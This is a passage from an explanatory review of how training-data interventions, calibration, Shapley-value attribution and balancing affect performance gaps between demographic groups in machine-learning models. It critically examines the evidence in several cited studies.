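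In the intensive care data, groups with a larger discrepancy had lower accuracy, and sources that reduced the discrepancy tended to raise accuracy. Tan and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the discrepancy plays a key role in the effect of added data. However, much of this relationship is arithmetic, because the discrepancy equals the error rate whenever all of a model's errors in a group are of the same type. This will often happen in small groups. For example, if a model makes one error among seven patients, both are 1/7, whatever caused the error. This may also explain why the caption of the relevant figure reports the correlation between changes in discrepancy and accuracy only for minority groups, although the text reports it for all groups.

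The researchers recommend adding the source that leaves the target group with the smallest discrepancy. To apply this rule, developers have to retrain the model with each candidate source and test it on labelled patients from the group. They could use the same tests to compare the group's accuracy, which is what they want to improve, so the rule saves no work. The researchers do not test the rule by choosing sources with one set of patients and measuring the result on another.

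A version that requires less retraining might be more useful. Before retraining, developers could check whether the existing model predicts too many or too few positives in the group, then look for a source with a base rate that would shift the predictions the other way. But changing the decision threshold for the group could correct the same discrepancy without new data, so a fair test would have to compare the two methods.

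### Does calibration protect against a bad source?

Tan and colleagues also tried calibrating the models after adding data. They used isotonic regression, which corrects each predicted risk without reversing the order of any two patients. They fitted the correction to 200 further patients from the same mixture of hospitals as the training data. According to the paper, combining added data with calibration gives the highest best-case results on average and also improves worst-case results.

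The first half of this claim fits the paper's figures. With calibration, the best source added 8.7 points for patients recorded as "Other" and 2.8 for white patients, both more than without calibration, but the gain for Black patients fell from 4.2 to 3.4.

The second half is true only for white patients, for whom the worst source rose from −3.4 to +1.2 points. For Black patients it fell from −4.1 to −5.9, and for patients recorded as "Other" it fell from −3.4 to −13.0. The change for Black patients is well within the reported uncertainty, but the change for "Other" patients is harder to attribute to chance. The simple average of the three groups also fell, from −3.6 to −5.9.

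One likely reason is that the same correction applied to everyone, though it was fitted mostly to white patients. In a hospital where 2% of patients are Black, a sample of 200 contains about four Black patients. Half of the training patients came from another hospital, so the correction may not have suited the target hospital either.

The paper also concludes that choosing a good source matters more than calibration. It bases this on comparing the best source without calibration to the worst source with it, which is bound to favour the choice of source. For the median source, calibration changed accuracy by +0.9 points for Black patients, −1.1 for "Other" patients and +1.5 for white patients. These changes are about as large as the effects of adding the median source.

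### Choosing individual examples

Developers can weight individual training examples instead of accepting or rejecting a whole source. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) learn a weight for each example. Like GSR, their method adjusts the weights in rounds to reduce the loss on a trusted set of target examples, but it is not limited to the model's last layer.

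They tested this on a model that predicts which of two chatbot answers people will prefer, trained on about 155,000 human judgements. The trusted set contained 6,796 judgements about science, mathematics and programming. On separate examples of the same kind, weighting reduced the loss by 15%, to 0.578, while keeping only the examples with the best TRAK scores gave a loss of 0.619. The study does not measure gaps between groups. A small group may also not have enough data for a trusted set; Hospital 199, for example, could supply at most 42 Black patients.

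An earlier method searches for examples that resemble a model's mistakes. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) uses CLIP, a network that represents images and captions as points in the same space. For each class, the method fits a flat boundary between held-out images the model classified correctly and those it misclassified. The direction perpendicular to this boundary points from typical successes to typical failures. The researchers could then find images far along this direction, or the caption that best matched it, such as "a photo of a white cat on grass".

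The researchers tested the method on a dataset with 20 broad classes, each made up of five narrower ones. They removed 75% of the training images from one narrow class in each broad class, so that beavers, for instance, became rare among the aquatic mammals. They then added 100 unused images per broad class. Images chosen along the failure direction helped the depleted classes more than random ones did. The chosen images raised overall accuracy from 69.6% to 72.0%, while random images raised it to 71.2%, so about two thirds of the gain came from having more data. All the images came from the same dataset, so the experiment shows that targeting works when there is no shift between sources.

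Where no spare images existed, an image generator made new ones from the captions. These images are a new data source with its own distribution. Adding 100 of them per class and retraining the last layer improved accuracy on real images that resembled the difficult captions, but overall accuracy fell from 79.1% to 77.8%.

### Generating examples for discovered groups

Rao, Han and Huang (2026), in *AIA²*, apply a similar idea to text without using any group labels:

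1. Cluster the training texts by their meaning and by the model's current predictions.
2. Compare the share of each label in a cluster with its share in the whole dataset. If the labels "normal", "offensive" and "hateful" make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data but 70%, 25% and 5% of a cluster, the cluster has deficits of 5 points for "offensive" and 15 for "hateful".
3. Select the cluster's most difficult examples with the missing labels, and ask a language model to rewrite them with the same label.
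4. Filter the results, add them to the training data, train again, and repeat.

The researchers compared AIA² with seven other methods on five datasets. Three involve classifying texts and two involve finding names and similar terms. The table shows results for the worst group, in percent, averaged over five runs. The measure is accuracy for the first three datasets and the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, for the others:

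| Dataset | AIA² | Best alternative | Standard deviation of AIA² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster tweets | 71.8 | 71.5 | 1.1 |
| Business reviews | 80.9 | 79.4 | 1.2 |
| Hate speech | 57.7 | 56.7 | 0.8 |
| Names in security documents | 60.5 | 60.1 | 1.9 |
| Names in specialist texts | 63.8 | 62.5 | 1.1 |

Even the gains for reviews and hate speech are at most about twice their standard error, and the other gains could easily be due to chance. When the researchers replaced the underlying classifier with a newer one, AIA² matched or did worse than the best alternative on all three classification tasks.

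There is better evidence that the generated text does more than change the mix of labels. When Rao and colleagues added copies of the selected examples instead of rewriting them, the worst group's score was 1.0 to 2.3 points lower on four datasets, though 0.4 points higher on the fifth.

They also found that accuracy improved most where the deficits shrank most, with a correlation between 0.70 and 0.77 across combinations of group and label in the three classification datasets. They conclude that filling the deficits is the main reason the method works. But a model trained on more hateful posts from one group will tend to classify more of that group's posts as hateful. It will then correctly classify more of the hateful ones, even if it has become no better at distinguishing them from the rest.

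The method also assumes that every cluster should have the same mix of labels as the whole dataset. If one company actually receives fewer bad reviews, adding artificial ones could make the model predict too many bad reviews for that company. That would create the kind of mean discrepancy that Tan and colleagues want to remove.

Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, generated 40,000 chest scan images, divided equally between the sexes, five age groups, and people with and without COVID-19. They scored classifiers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random guessing. A classifier trained on 58,499 real images scored 0.78 on average across ten groups and 0.17 in the worst one. A classifier trained on 40,000 real images plus the synthetic ones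 scored 0.85 and 0.31, but adding the synthetic images to only 500 real ones made performance worse.

Training first on the synthetic images and then on just 585 real ones gave 0.83 on average and 0.52 in the worst group. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) reports a smaller benefit from training in the same order on chest X-rays. The gap in missed disease between the best-served and worst-served groups narrowed from 0.123 to 0.099 in one collection and from 0.614 to 0.519 in another, though the confidence intervals overlapped.

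Ibrahim and colleagues describe their result as a hundredfold reduction in the real data needed. But they trained their image generator on 62,829 other real images, more than the full training set of the classifier it was meant to improve. The paper's description of the data suggests that they also tested the classifiers on those images. If so, the synthetic images may have carried information about the test patients. A fairer comparison would add the generator's real training images directly to the classifier's training data and test on patients whose images were not used to train either model. It is also unclear how well the synthetic images represent the intended groups, because a separate classifier identified the requested age group in only 33% to 37% of them, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

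## How explanations by training data relate to explanations by input features

Feature attribution scores a finished model's input features by how much each contributes to the model's output, without changing the training data. It shares much of its mathematics with data attribution, but neither can replace the other, because feature scores don't show what is wrong with the training data and a list of harmful examples doesn't show which feature the model misuses.

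### Splitting a gap between features

Many feature scores are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to develop a popular method called SHAP. To explain a prediction about one person, SHAP treats the features as the players. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in the set S have this person's values and all the others take values from a background sample of people. With k features, the Shapley value of feature j is:

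φ_j = sum over all S without j of [|S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and the first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly those features come before j. The formula gives the average change in the output when we add j, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. The values for all features add up to the difference between the prediction for this person and the average prediction.

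The order in which we add features matters when they interact. Suppose a model outputs 1 for people who have both a high income and a spouse, and 0 for everyone else, and nobody in the background sample has either. For a person with both, the feature we add first changes nothing and the one we add second raises the output by 1. Each feature gets 0.5 when we average over the two orders.

In a linear model, the order makes no difference. Imagine a lender that scores loan applicants as follows, with income in thousands of dollars and "married" equal to 1 or 0:

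score = 0.01 × income + 0.20 × married

Each feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the background average. When we average these values within each group and subtract, the background average cancels. If men earn $50,000 on average and 70% are married, while women earn $40,000 and 40% are married, then:

gap in mean score = 0.01 × (50 − 40) + 0.20 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16

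Income accounts for 0.10 of the gap and marital status for 0.06. The gap can be split this way for any model because SHAP values always add up to the model's output (SHAP, *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*). *Explainability for fair machine learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) applies the Shapley formula directly to the gap. It divides each person's score by the share of people in their group and reverses the sign for one of the groups, so that the average over everyone equals the gap.

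Groups with equal averages can still differ greatly. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an example with two features that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a score equal to the first minus the second. People whose two features are equal form one group, and they all score 0. Everyone else is in the other group, where scores of 1 and −1 are equally common. Both groups have the same mean score and the same mean for each feature, so no feature appears to contribute to a gap. But a lender that approves scores above 0.5 would approve half of the group whose features differ and nobody in the other.

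*On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) adds that scores for separate features ignore how the features affect one another. If marriage raises some people's incomes, part of the 0.10 that we credited to income may be due to marriage.

These splits also concern the model's scores, not its errors. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) instead splits a performance gap between two settings, such as two hospitals, into a part due to differences in the inputs and a part due to differences in how inputs relate to outcomes. It then divides each part among the variables. This is closer to what a developer with an accuracy gap needs, but it requires true outcomes from both settings.

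### Shapley values for training examples

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *Data Shapley*, applied the same formula to training data. The players are now the n training examples, or whole sources such as hospitals, and V(S) is the performance of a model trained only on the data in S:

φ_i = sum over all S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)]

Up to a constant factor, this is the only formula that meets three requirements:

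- An example that never changes performance, whatever else is in the training set, has a value of zero.
- Two examples that always have the same effect have the same value.
- If performance is the sum of two measures, an example's value is the sum of its values for each.

Because values add up in this way, an example's value for the gap between groups A and B is its value for performance on A minus its value for performance on B.

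Suppose the lender's training data came from two branches. A model trained on branch 1 alone has a gap in mean score of 0.06, one trained on branch 2 alone has a gap of 0.14, and the model trained on both has the gap of 0.16. A model with no training data gives everyone the same score, so it has no gap. Branch 1 adds 0.06 if it comes first and 0.02 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.04. Branch 2 adds 0.14 or 0.10, so its value is 0.12. Leave-one-out retraining would give 0.02 and 0.10, which leaves 0.04 of the gap unexplained because the branches partly duplicate each other.

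SHAP can simulate removing an input feature by running more predictions on a finished model, but removing training data requires another training run. Retraining on every subset is infeasible because 1,000 examples have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets. Ghorbani and Zou therefore add examples one at a time in random order, retraining after each. They stop each pass when performance is about as good as with all the data, and average each example's effect on performance over many orders.

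Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, find similar parallels throughout the field:

| Technique | Applied to input features | Applied to training data |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one item | Cover part of an image | Leave-one-out retraining |
| Average over many subsets | SHAP | Data Shapley |
| Use gradients | Slope of the output for each feature | Influence functions |
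| Fit a linear model | LIME, which imitates the model near one input | Datamodels |

They argue that these methods differ mainly in what they perturb, and that the same techniques work for parts of the model, such as neurons. They warn against relying on only one kind of method. For instance, feature attribution may not show that a model uses a sensitive feature, even though some of the model's neurons encode a biased pattern.

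Ghorbani and Zou mislabelled 10% or 20% of the examples in three datasets, and most of the mislabelled examples were among those with the lowest Data Shapley values. Leave-one-out scores found these errors reasonably well for one of the three models, but did about as badly as random inspection for the other two.

In another experiment, Ghorbani and Zou trained a model to tell men from women in face photographs, only 21% of which showed women. They valued each photograph by its effect on the model's performance on a test set balanced by sex and skin colour, then removed photographs with negative values and gave more weight to those with high values. Accuracy on 400 held-out photographs rose from 84.1% to 91.5%. All the photographs with negative values showed men, and the most valuable 20% showed women. The method therefore greatly increased women's weight in the training data, so simply balancing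 the number of men and women might have achieved much of the same gain.

An example's value also depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure, the rest of the training data and the validation set. *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) is about how the structure of the validation set distorts these values. If the validation set contains few older patients, for example, the values will mostly reflect which examples improve predictions for younger ones.

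### Why feature attribution cannot identify a cause in the data

SHAP and similar methods need only a trained model f and a set of inputs X, which includes the background sample. Write A(f, X) for the resulting scores. If training sets D₁ and D₂ yield the same model, then:

A(f(D₁), X) = A(f(D₂), X)

No pattern in the scores can therefore reveal which of the two training sets the model came from, or whether either contains a fault.

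The lender's model gives marital status a weight of 0.20. At least three different histories could have produced it:

| Why marriage predicts repayment in the data | Repair |
|---|---|
| Married applicants really do repay more often, even with the same household income | No error to correct; the lender can look for better variables or decide not to use marital status |
| Recorded income leaves out the spouse's income, so marriage stands in for it | Record household income |
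| Loan officers excused late payments by married people but recorded those by single people as defaults | Correct the labels |

In all three cases, SHAP attributes 0.06 of the gap to marital status. If the lender deletes the column, it may discard accurate information in the first case. In the second, deleting the column makes the model underestimate what married couples can afford. In the third, the model may still predict the biased labels from other features related to marriage.

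Retraining on corrected data can distinguish these cases. Correcting the labels would reduce the weight on marriage only in the third case, and using household incomes would reduce it only in the second. But the lender would need payment logs or payslips for these corrections. If the recorded data are identical in all three cases, no calculation on those data alone, including data attribution, can distinguish them. For the same reason, Gopher's finding about household income in the Adult data also depended on outside knowledge.

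The argument has two qualifications. First, developers often draw the background sample from the training set, so the scores may reflect which inputs that set contains. The scores still cannot reflect whether its labels are right, except through what the model has learned from them. Second, *On Explaining Unfairness* describes Shapley methods that retrain the model on different subsets of the features. Removing a column and retraining changes the training data, so these scores can differ between training sets that yield the same full model. Even so, the lender would learn only how much the column matters, not why it predicts repayment.

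Feature attribution is still useful for deciding where to look. Surve and Pradhan describe a data scientist whose credit model favours people aged 45 or over. She learns from SHAP and LIME that age, credit history and checking account status matter most to the predictions. She can then check how the bank recorded these three features, but she doesn't know which training records to check.

### What a list of harmful examples leaves out

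Deleting a training example removes all of its feature values at once, so a list of harmful examples does not show which of their features cause the harm.

Ghorbani and Zou ran into this problem when they valued 22 British health centres as sources of training data for predicting colon cancer. The Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value, and they had to examine the features to find out why. Age was the strongest predictor in the whole population, but it did not differ significantly between healthy and diagnosed patients in Nottingham. They suggest that this is why the centre's data did harm. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the data. The training set also had only 3,180 patients, an average of about 145 per centre, so a real age difference in one centre could easily fail to reach significance.

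In the lender's case, we have one split of the gap by feature (0.10 and 0.06) and another by branch (0.04 and 0.12). Neither shows whether branch 2 widened the gap through income or through marital status. To find out, we can split the gap by feature for every retrained model. Suppose income and marital status contribute 0.05 and 0.01 in the model trained on branch 1, and 0.08 and 0.06 in the model trained on branch 2. When we apply the Shapley formula to each feature's contribution, we get:

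| Source | Through income | Through marital status | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch 1 | 0.035 | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| Branch 2 | 0.065 | 0.055 | 0.12 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

Almost all of the contribution from marital status comes from branch 2, so the lender should start by checking how that branch recorded incomes and defaults for married and single people. The table narrows the search to particular records and one feature, but it can't show which of the three histories is true.

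*FairSHAP* (2025) combines the two approaches differently, using Shapley values for features to choose which values in which training records to modify. It reports smaller gaps between groups in the rate of positive answers and in sensitivity.

### Groups in which a feature matters unusually much

*Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations* (Chang, Fishman and Neel, 2024) uses feature attribution to decide which part of the data to investigate. Its motivating example comes from Cynthia Dwork. Suppose bright students in the majority tend to study finance, while bright students in a minority tend to study mathematics. A model that selects finance students will find most of the bright students in the majority but miss those in the minority. A different feature is informative in each group, and seeing this might lead an analyst to the problem.

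For a feature j and a group g, let F(j, x) be the feature's importance for record x, such as its SHAP value, and let g(x) be 1 if the record belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. Fractions are also possible, for example for people who belong to two ethnic groups. The average feature importance disparity is the expected value of:

|[sum of g(x) · F(j, x)] / [sum of g(x)] − [sum of F(j, x)] / n|

A feature's disparity for a group is the difference between its average importance in the group and in the whole dataset. For example, in a model that predicts income from census records, education had an average SHAP value of 0.15 in a group defined mainly by being Asian American and 0.023 overall, a disparity of about 0.13.

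Because groups can combine several sensitive attributes, there are too many to check one by one. For each feature and a chosen range of group sizes, the search works as follows:

1. Calculate the feature's importance for every record, and treat it as the cost of putting that record in the group.
2. Use linear regression to predict the costs from the sensitive attributes, and put every record with a negative predicted cost in the group.
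3. If the group is too small, lower all the costs by the same amount. If it is too large, raise them. Repeat until the result settles.
4. Reverse the signs of the importance scores and search again, because the disparity can go in either direction.
5. Keep the group of acceptable size with the largest disparity, and measure it again on held-out data.

Chang and colleagues prove that such a search comes close to the largest disparity if it can always find the group that minimizes its objective, but linear regression does not guarantee this. They tried the search on data about students, criminal defendants, bank customers and census respondents, with four measures of importance. They found groups with large disparities in all 16 combinations of dataset, prediction target and importance measure. In about half, defining groups by a combination of attributes revealed a larger disparity than defining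 them by one attribute at a time.

A group can have a large disparity for a feature even when the model treats that feature the same way for everyone. In a linear model, a feature's average SHAP value in a group is its weight times the difference between the group's mean and the overall mean. If half of the lender's applicants are women, their disparity for income is |0.01 × (40 − 45)| = 0.05, even though the model gives everyone's income the same weight. The result for Asian Americans could likewise arise because they have more education on average. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that correlations between the feature and the attributes that define the group may explain part of a disparity.

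Positive and negative scores can also cancel in the overall average. Chang and colleagues report that age was 225 times as important on average in one census group as in the whole population, although the rounded figures in their table give a ratio of about 160. The ratio is so large mainly because the overall average for age is only 0.0007 in absolute value, and age could still matter a great deal to individual predictions.

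One of their four measures avoids this problem by fitting a separate linear regression to the group and comparing its weights with those for everyone. This is closer to what Dwork's example requires, but the results are less stable. In the student data, the weight for having a father who works from home was 21.7 overall and −4.0 in one group. That group had roughly six people, 3% of a test set of about 200 students, and the dataset has 32 features.

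Their main case study uses the COMPAS data on reoffending. The number of prior offences was substantially more important in a group of mostly Native American and African American men, who made up about 9% of the training data. The model's accuracy for this group was about 1% lower than for everyone, and its false positive rate was about 1% higher. A separate model for the group raised accuracy by 7% and lowered the false positive rate by 7.5%. Removing the number of prior offences as a feature instead moderately reduced the fairness disparity but noticeably harmed overall performance.

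The gain from a separate model suggests that a pattern learned from everyone fit this group poorly, but the gain may be partly due to chance, since a test set of 20% would contain only about 110 of the group's members. The gain also does not explain why the pattern differed. Chang and colleagues suggest that police may treat these men differently, which could distort the records of prior offences, of reoffending, or both, and these faults would need different repairs.

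The researchers also created a disparity in artificial data on 4,000 people by multiplying one feature's effect on the outcome by 50 for older Hispanic people. The group with the largest disparity included 64% of those people, but the altered feature ranked only third, with a disparity of 1.78. Being Hispanic scored 27.13 and age 10.6, because the change had made being an older Hispanic person a strong predictor. In this test, the search was better at finding the affected people than at identifying the altered feature.

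### Removing records and rechecking feature importance

In FairDebugger, Surve and Pradhan start with the training data instead, using a search like Gopher's to find subsets whose removal shrinks the gap between groups in a random forest. They then check whether removing those subsets makes the model rely less on sensitive attributes.

To avoid retraining the whole forest, the system uses trees that need little computation to unlearn a record. The splits near the top of each tree are random, so they rarely need to change when a record is deleted. For lower splits, each tree stores counts and alternative thresholds. It rebuilds only the branches where the deletion changes the choice of split.

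The table shows four of the results, which use the same datasets and groups as Gopher's tests. Three rows use statistical parity, and the German Credit row uses predictive parity, which compares how often positive predictions are correct.

| Dataset | Records removed | Share of training data | Fall in the gap | Change in feature importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Middle-aged people in sales | 6.5% | 36.4% | Sex −34.4%, occupation +30.5% |
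| Adult | Clerical workers | 12.3% | 35.5% | Sex −34.9%, occupation +41.8% |
| German Credit | People 1 to 4 years in their job with a critical credit history | 8.1% | 20.8% | Being a married, divorced or separated woman −38.6% |
| Police stops | Women | 6.5% | 100% | Being male −100% |

The result for people in sales is consistent with the model having learned from their records to rely on sex. Removing these records would have reduced a gap of 0.20 to about 0.13, and it improved the model's accuracy by 1%. But sex may also have become less important because the model switched to a substitute, such as whether a person is recorded as a husband. Removing random sets of records of the same size would show how much the importance of sex varies by chance.

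The German Credit result is weaker evidence. The feature that became less important describes sex and marital status, so this change does not explain why the gap between older and younger people shrank.

In the police data, the importance of sex was bound to fall. When the training data contains only men, sex is the same in every record, so no tree can split on it. The model also learns nothing about women, so deleting their records is hardly a repair. Surve and Pradhan report that this deletion removed exactly 100% of the racial gap on all three of their fairness measures. This seems unlikely unless the figures are capped at 100%, in which case the gap may have reversed.

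The estimates also contain some error. In tests on German Credit, unlearning agreed well with full retraining for subsets of up to 5% of the data, but the two could differ by as much as 25% for subsets between 5% and 15%. Every row in the table falls in that larger range.

### What developers do with explanations based on training data

The term "data-centric explanation" has more than one meaning. Anik and Bunt used it in 2021 for descriptions of a training set for end users, such as how its makers collected it and whom it covers. Such a description could alert a user that the data include few older patients, but it does not estimate the effect of adding more.

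Little research examines how people use training data attribution. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023) notes that earlier interview studies mainly concerned feature attribution. In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024), Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning, mostly in fields such as health and recruitment. Six developed models and four used them.

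None of the ten developers had heard of training data attribution. They already treated data as the main source of faults and often responded to a problem by cleaning the data or collecting more. Those who used feature attribution mostly relied on ready-made tools like SHAP, for example to check one prediction or to persuade a customer. One developer suggested combining feature attribution with data attribution.

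The researchers then gave 31 developers a mock-up of a debugging tool. Each developer saw a misclassified bird photograph and a wrong credit decision, and chose which information about the training data would best explain each error. They could ask what would happen if the tool removed examples, changed their labels or gave them ten times as much weight. They could also choose how to measure the effect and see between one and ten examples. These were the 61 recorded choices:

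| Choice | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Give examples more weight | 24 |
| Remove examples | 23 |
| Change labels | 14 |
| See ten examples | 39 |
| See three to nine examples | 22 |
| See one or two examples | 0 |

Much data attribution research estimates how removing a single example would change the loss, but none of the developers chose that combination. They wanted groups of examples so they could tell whether an error was part of a pattern. This preference supports methods such as Gopher and FairDebugger, which describe whole subsets. The developers could choose to see at most ten examples, so some might have wanted more.

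Developers showed no significant preference for one action or one measure of the effect. They chose actions that fitted their own theory of the error. For example, those who thought the training images lacked variety wanted to add data, and those who suspected that certain examples were causing the error wanted to see the effect of removing them. Such a tool could help developers test a theory, but it could also lead them to examine only the cause they already suspect.

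Some developers tried every setting and submitted the one that improved performance most. The study measured what developers preferred, not whether they found the cause. It also showed them one error at a time instead of a gap between groups. Several said they would rather see similar errors together, which is closer to how someone would investigate a subgroup.

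## Whether a repair that closes a gap shows what caused it

Most data interventions support an explanation through the same inference. Developers suspect that some property of the training data, such as a shortage of older patients, is responsible for a gap. They change it, retrain the model, find a smaller gap, and conclude that the property caused the original one. This conclusion is safe only if:

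- the gap shrank by more than chance could explain
- it shrank because the worse-served group gained, not because the better-served group lost
- the change affected only the suspected cause
- the gap was not one that even the best possible predictor would have
- no other repair would have closed the gap equally well

### Ruling out chance

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* compared the effect of the random seed with that of a deliberate change by training a speech recogniser at three levels of audio compression, with three seeds for each. It measured the gap between ethnic groups as the difference between the highest and lowest group error rates, divided by the overall error rate. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in this gap and compression for 8.3%. Someone who trained a single model at each level could easily have credited compression with a difference that came from the seed.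 For the gaps between sexes and between age groups, however, compression accounted for about 90% of the variation.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to identify unusual training runs. Across six seeds, error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings like those used in training, but by 8.57 points on a different collection.

The usual remedy is to train several models on each dataset and compare the averages. Let σ be the standard deviation of the gap between seeds, and δ the smallest change that developers want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, they need:

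runs on each training set ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

If σ is 2 percentage points, detecting a change of 2 points takes 16 runs on each training set, and detecting a change of 4 points takes four. Developers have to estimate σ from a few runs, so these run counts are rough.

Saved copies of the model from a single training run may be enough to estimate σ, instead of dozens of separate runs. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* found that the gap varied about as much between successive passes through the data in one run as between separate runs. But its networks were small and trained for 300 passes, while large models often train for only one or a few.

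Training with more seeds does not compensate for a small test set, nor does a larger test set compensate for too few seeds. When the speech researchers enlarged one test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the error bar on one measure of the gap shrank to a ninth of its width, but the spread between seeds hardly changed. At the hospitals that Tan and colleagues studied, some groups had so few test patients that a single patient could change accuracy by several points, however many models the researchers trained. Researchers often calculate error bars by repeatedly resampling the test set, but *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that this method is unreliable for extremely small groups.

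Some gains are too large to attribute easily to random seeds. D3M raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 29 points, but many other gains in this field are only a point or two.

### Which group changed

Suppose a model identifies 90% of the ill patients in group A and 70% of those in group B. Three different repairs could each reduce the gap from 20 to 5 points. The last column assumes 1,000 ill patients in each group:

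| Result | Sensitivity, group A | Sensitivity, group B | Gap | Ill patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 400 |
| B gains | 90% | 85% | 5 points | 250 |
| A loses | 75% | 70% | 5 points | 550 |
| Both lose | 65% | 60% | 5 points | 750 |

The fall in the gap is the change in B minus the change in A. For example, when B loses 10 points and A loses 25, the gap falls by −10 − (−25) = 15 points. All three repairs would look equally good in a study that reported only the gap.

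Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, criticise what philosophers call levelling down, which means achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off. They are concerned with losses that don't help the other group, such as additional missed cancers in screening. They recommend requiring a minimum level of performance for every group rather than equal performance. A useless model can also score well on an equality measure, because a classifier that gives everyone the same answer has equal sensitivity in every group (*OxEnsemble*, 2025).

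Levelling down also happens in practice. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) tested fairness methods on celebrity photographs, with men and women as the groups. Existing methods, including oversampling, improved the usual fairness measures but lowered accuracy for both sexes. The paper attributes this to the size of the networks, which fit their training images almost perfectly. This leaves hardly any gap in the training data to correct, and the gap on new images comes mainly from variance. A method that does not use held-out data can still shrink that gap by making the model worse for everyone.

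Adding training data can raise accuracy for the worse-served group while widening a gap between groups. When Zietlow and colleagues added synthetic images to a training set of 10,000 photographs, accuracy for the worse-served sex rose slightly, from 85.7% to 85.9%, but the gap in sensitivity between the sexes grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points. With a larger training set and groups defined by both sex and label, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, and the sensitivity gap fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points. The second result is much better evidence of a successful repair, although overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

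A repair that closes the gap by lowering the better-served group's accuracy can still give evidence about the cause. If deleting half of group A's records lowers its accuracy to group B's level, A's advantage may have come from having more records. But almost any damage to the training data can lower accuracy, so developers would have to show that other deletions of the same size do not have this effect. Even then, they would have explained only why the model does well on A, and would still need to find out why it does badly on B.

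### Changing only the suspected cause

A training set might contain 1,000 records, 600 of them from group A, including 150 from ill patients. Developers suspect that 200 of A's healthy records contain faulty measurements, and delete them. This also makes the training set 20% smaller, reduces group A's share of it from 60% to 50%, and raises the proportion of A's records that come from ill patients from 25% to 37.5%. If the performance gap then shrinks, the cause could be the removal of faulty measurements or any of these other changes.

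Deleting 200 random healthy records from group A would change the size, mix and base rate in the same way. If the gap shrinks just as much, the developers have no evidence that the faulty measurements mattered. Correcting the measurements would be a better test, because it keeps every record.

Balancing looks more precise than deletion because it targets the link between a label and an attribute. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, worked out when it succeeds. They study joint balancing, which gives each example with label y and attribute z the weight:

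weight = P(y) × P(z) / P(y, z)

If half of all patients are ill, half have a pacemaker, and 40% are ill and have a pacemaker, each patient in the last group gets a weight of 0.25/0.40, or about 0.63. After this reweighting, pacemakers no longer predict illness.

Schrouff and colleagues divide the content of each input into a core part, which is related to the label but not directly to the attribute, and the rest. In wildlife photographs, the core part is the animal. The rest includes the background and anything that depends on both, such as fur that varies with the habitat. They prove that the best predictor on the balanced data uses only the core part, and performs equally well however strong the link between label and attribute is, if two conditions hold in the original data:

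- Among examples with the same attribute, the rest is unrelated to both the label and the core part.
- Among examples with the same label, the core part is unrelated to the attribute.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The researchers tested balancing on handwritten digits with a coloured strip at the top, where the task was to tell low digits from high ones. They also used product reviews, where the task was to predict whether readers had found a review helpful, and altered the spelling of common words to create the attribute. They tested every model on data without a link between label and attribute:

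| Training data | Conditions hold? | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, not balanced | n/a | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Digits, balanced | Yes | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Digits with a second mark linked to the label, balanced by colour | No | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Digits whose colour depends on both label and attribute, balanced | No | 67.2% | 0.0% |
| Reviews, only labels balanced | n/a | 55.8% | 9.2% |
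| Reviews, label and attribute balanced | No | 58.3% | 39.9% |

The digits with a second mark show that a failed repair does not rule out a suspected cause. Someone who balanced the data by colour and still found a weak group might conclude that colour had never mattered, when the model could have switched from using colour to using the second mark.

The researchers also prove that joint balancing does not always remove one link without changing others. Suppose that half of the reviews at each of two shops are clearly written, but shop B's customers rate reviews more generously. They rate 80% of clear reviews and 40% of unclear ones as helpful, compared with 60% and 20% at shop A. To make helpful ratings equally common at both shops, balancing gives more weight to helpful reviews from shop A and unhelpful ones from shop B. In the balanced data, 54% of shop A's reviews are clear, compared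 with 46% of shop B's. Balancing therefore removes the link between shop and rating but creates one between shop and writing quality.

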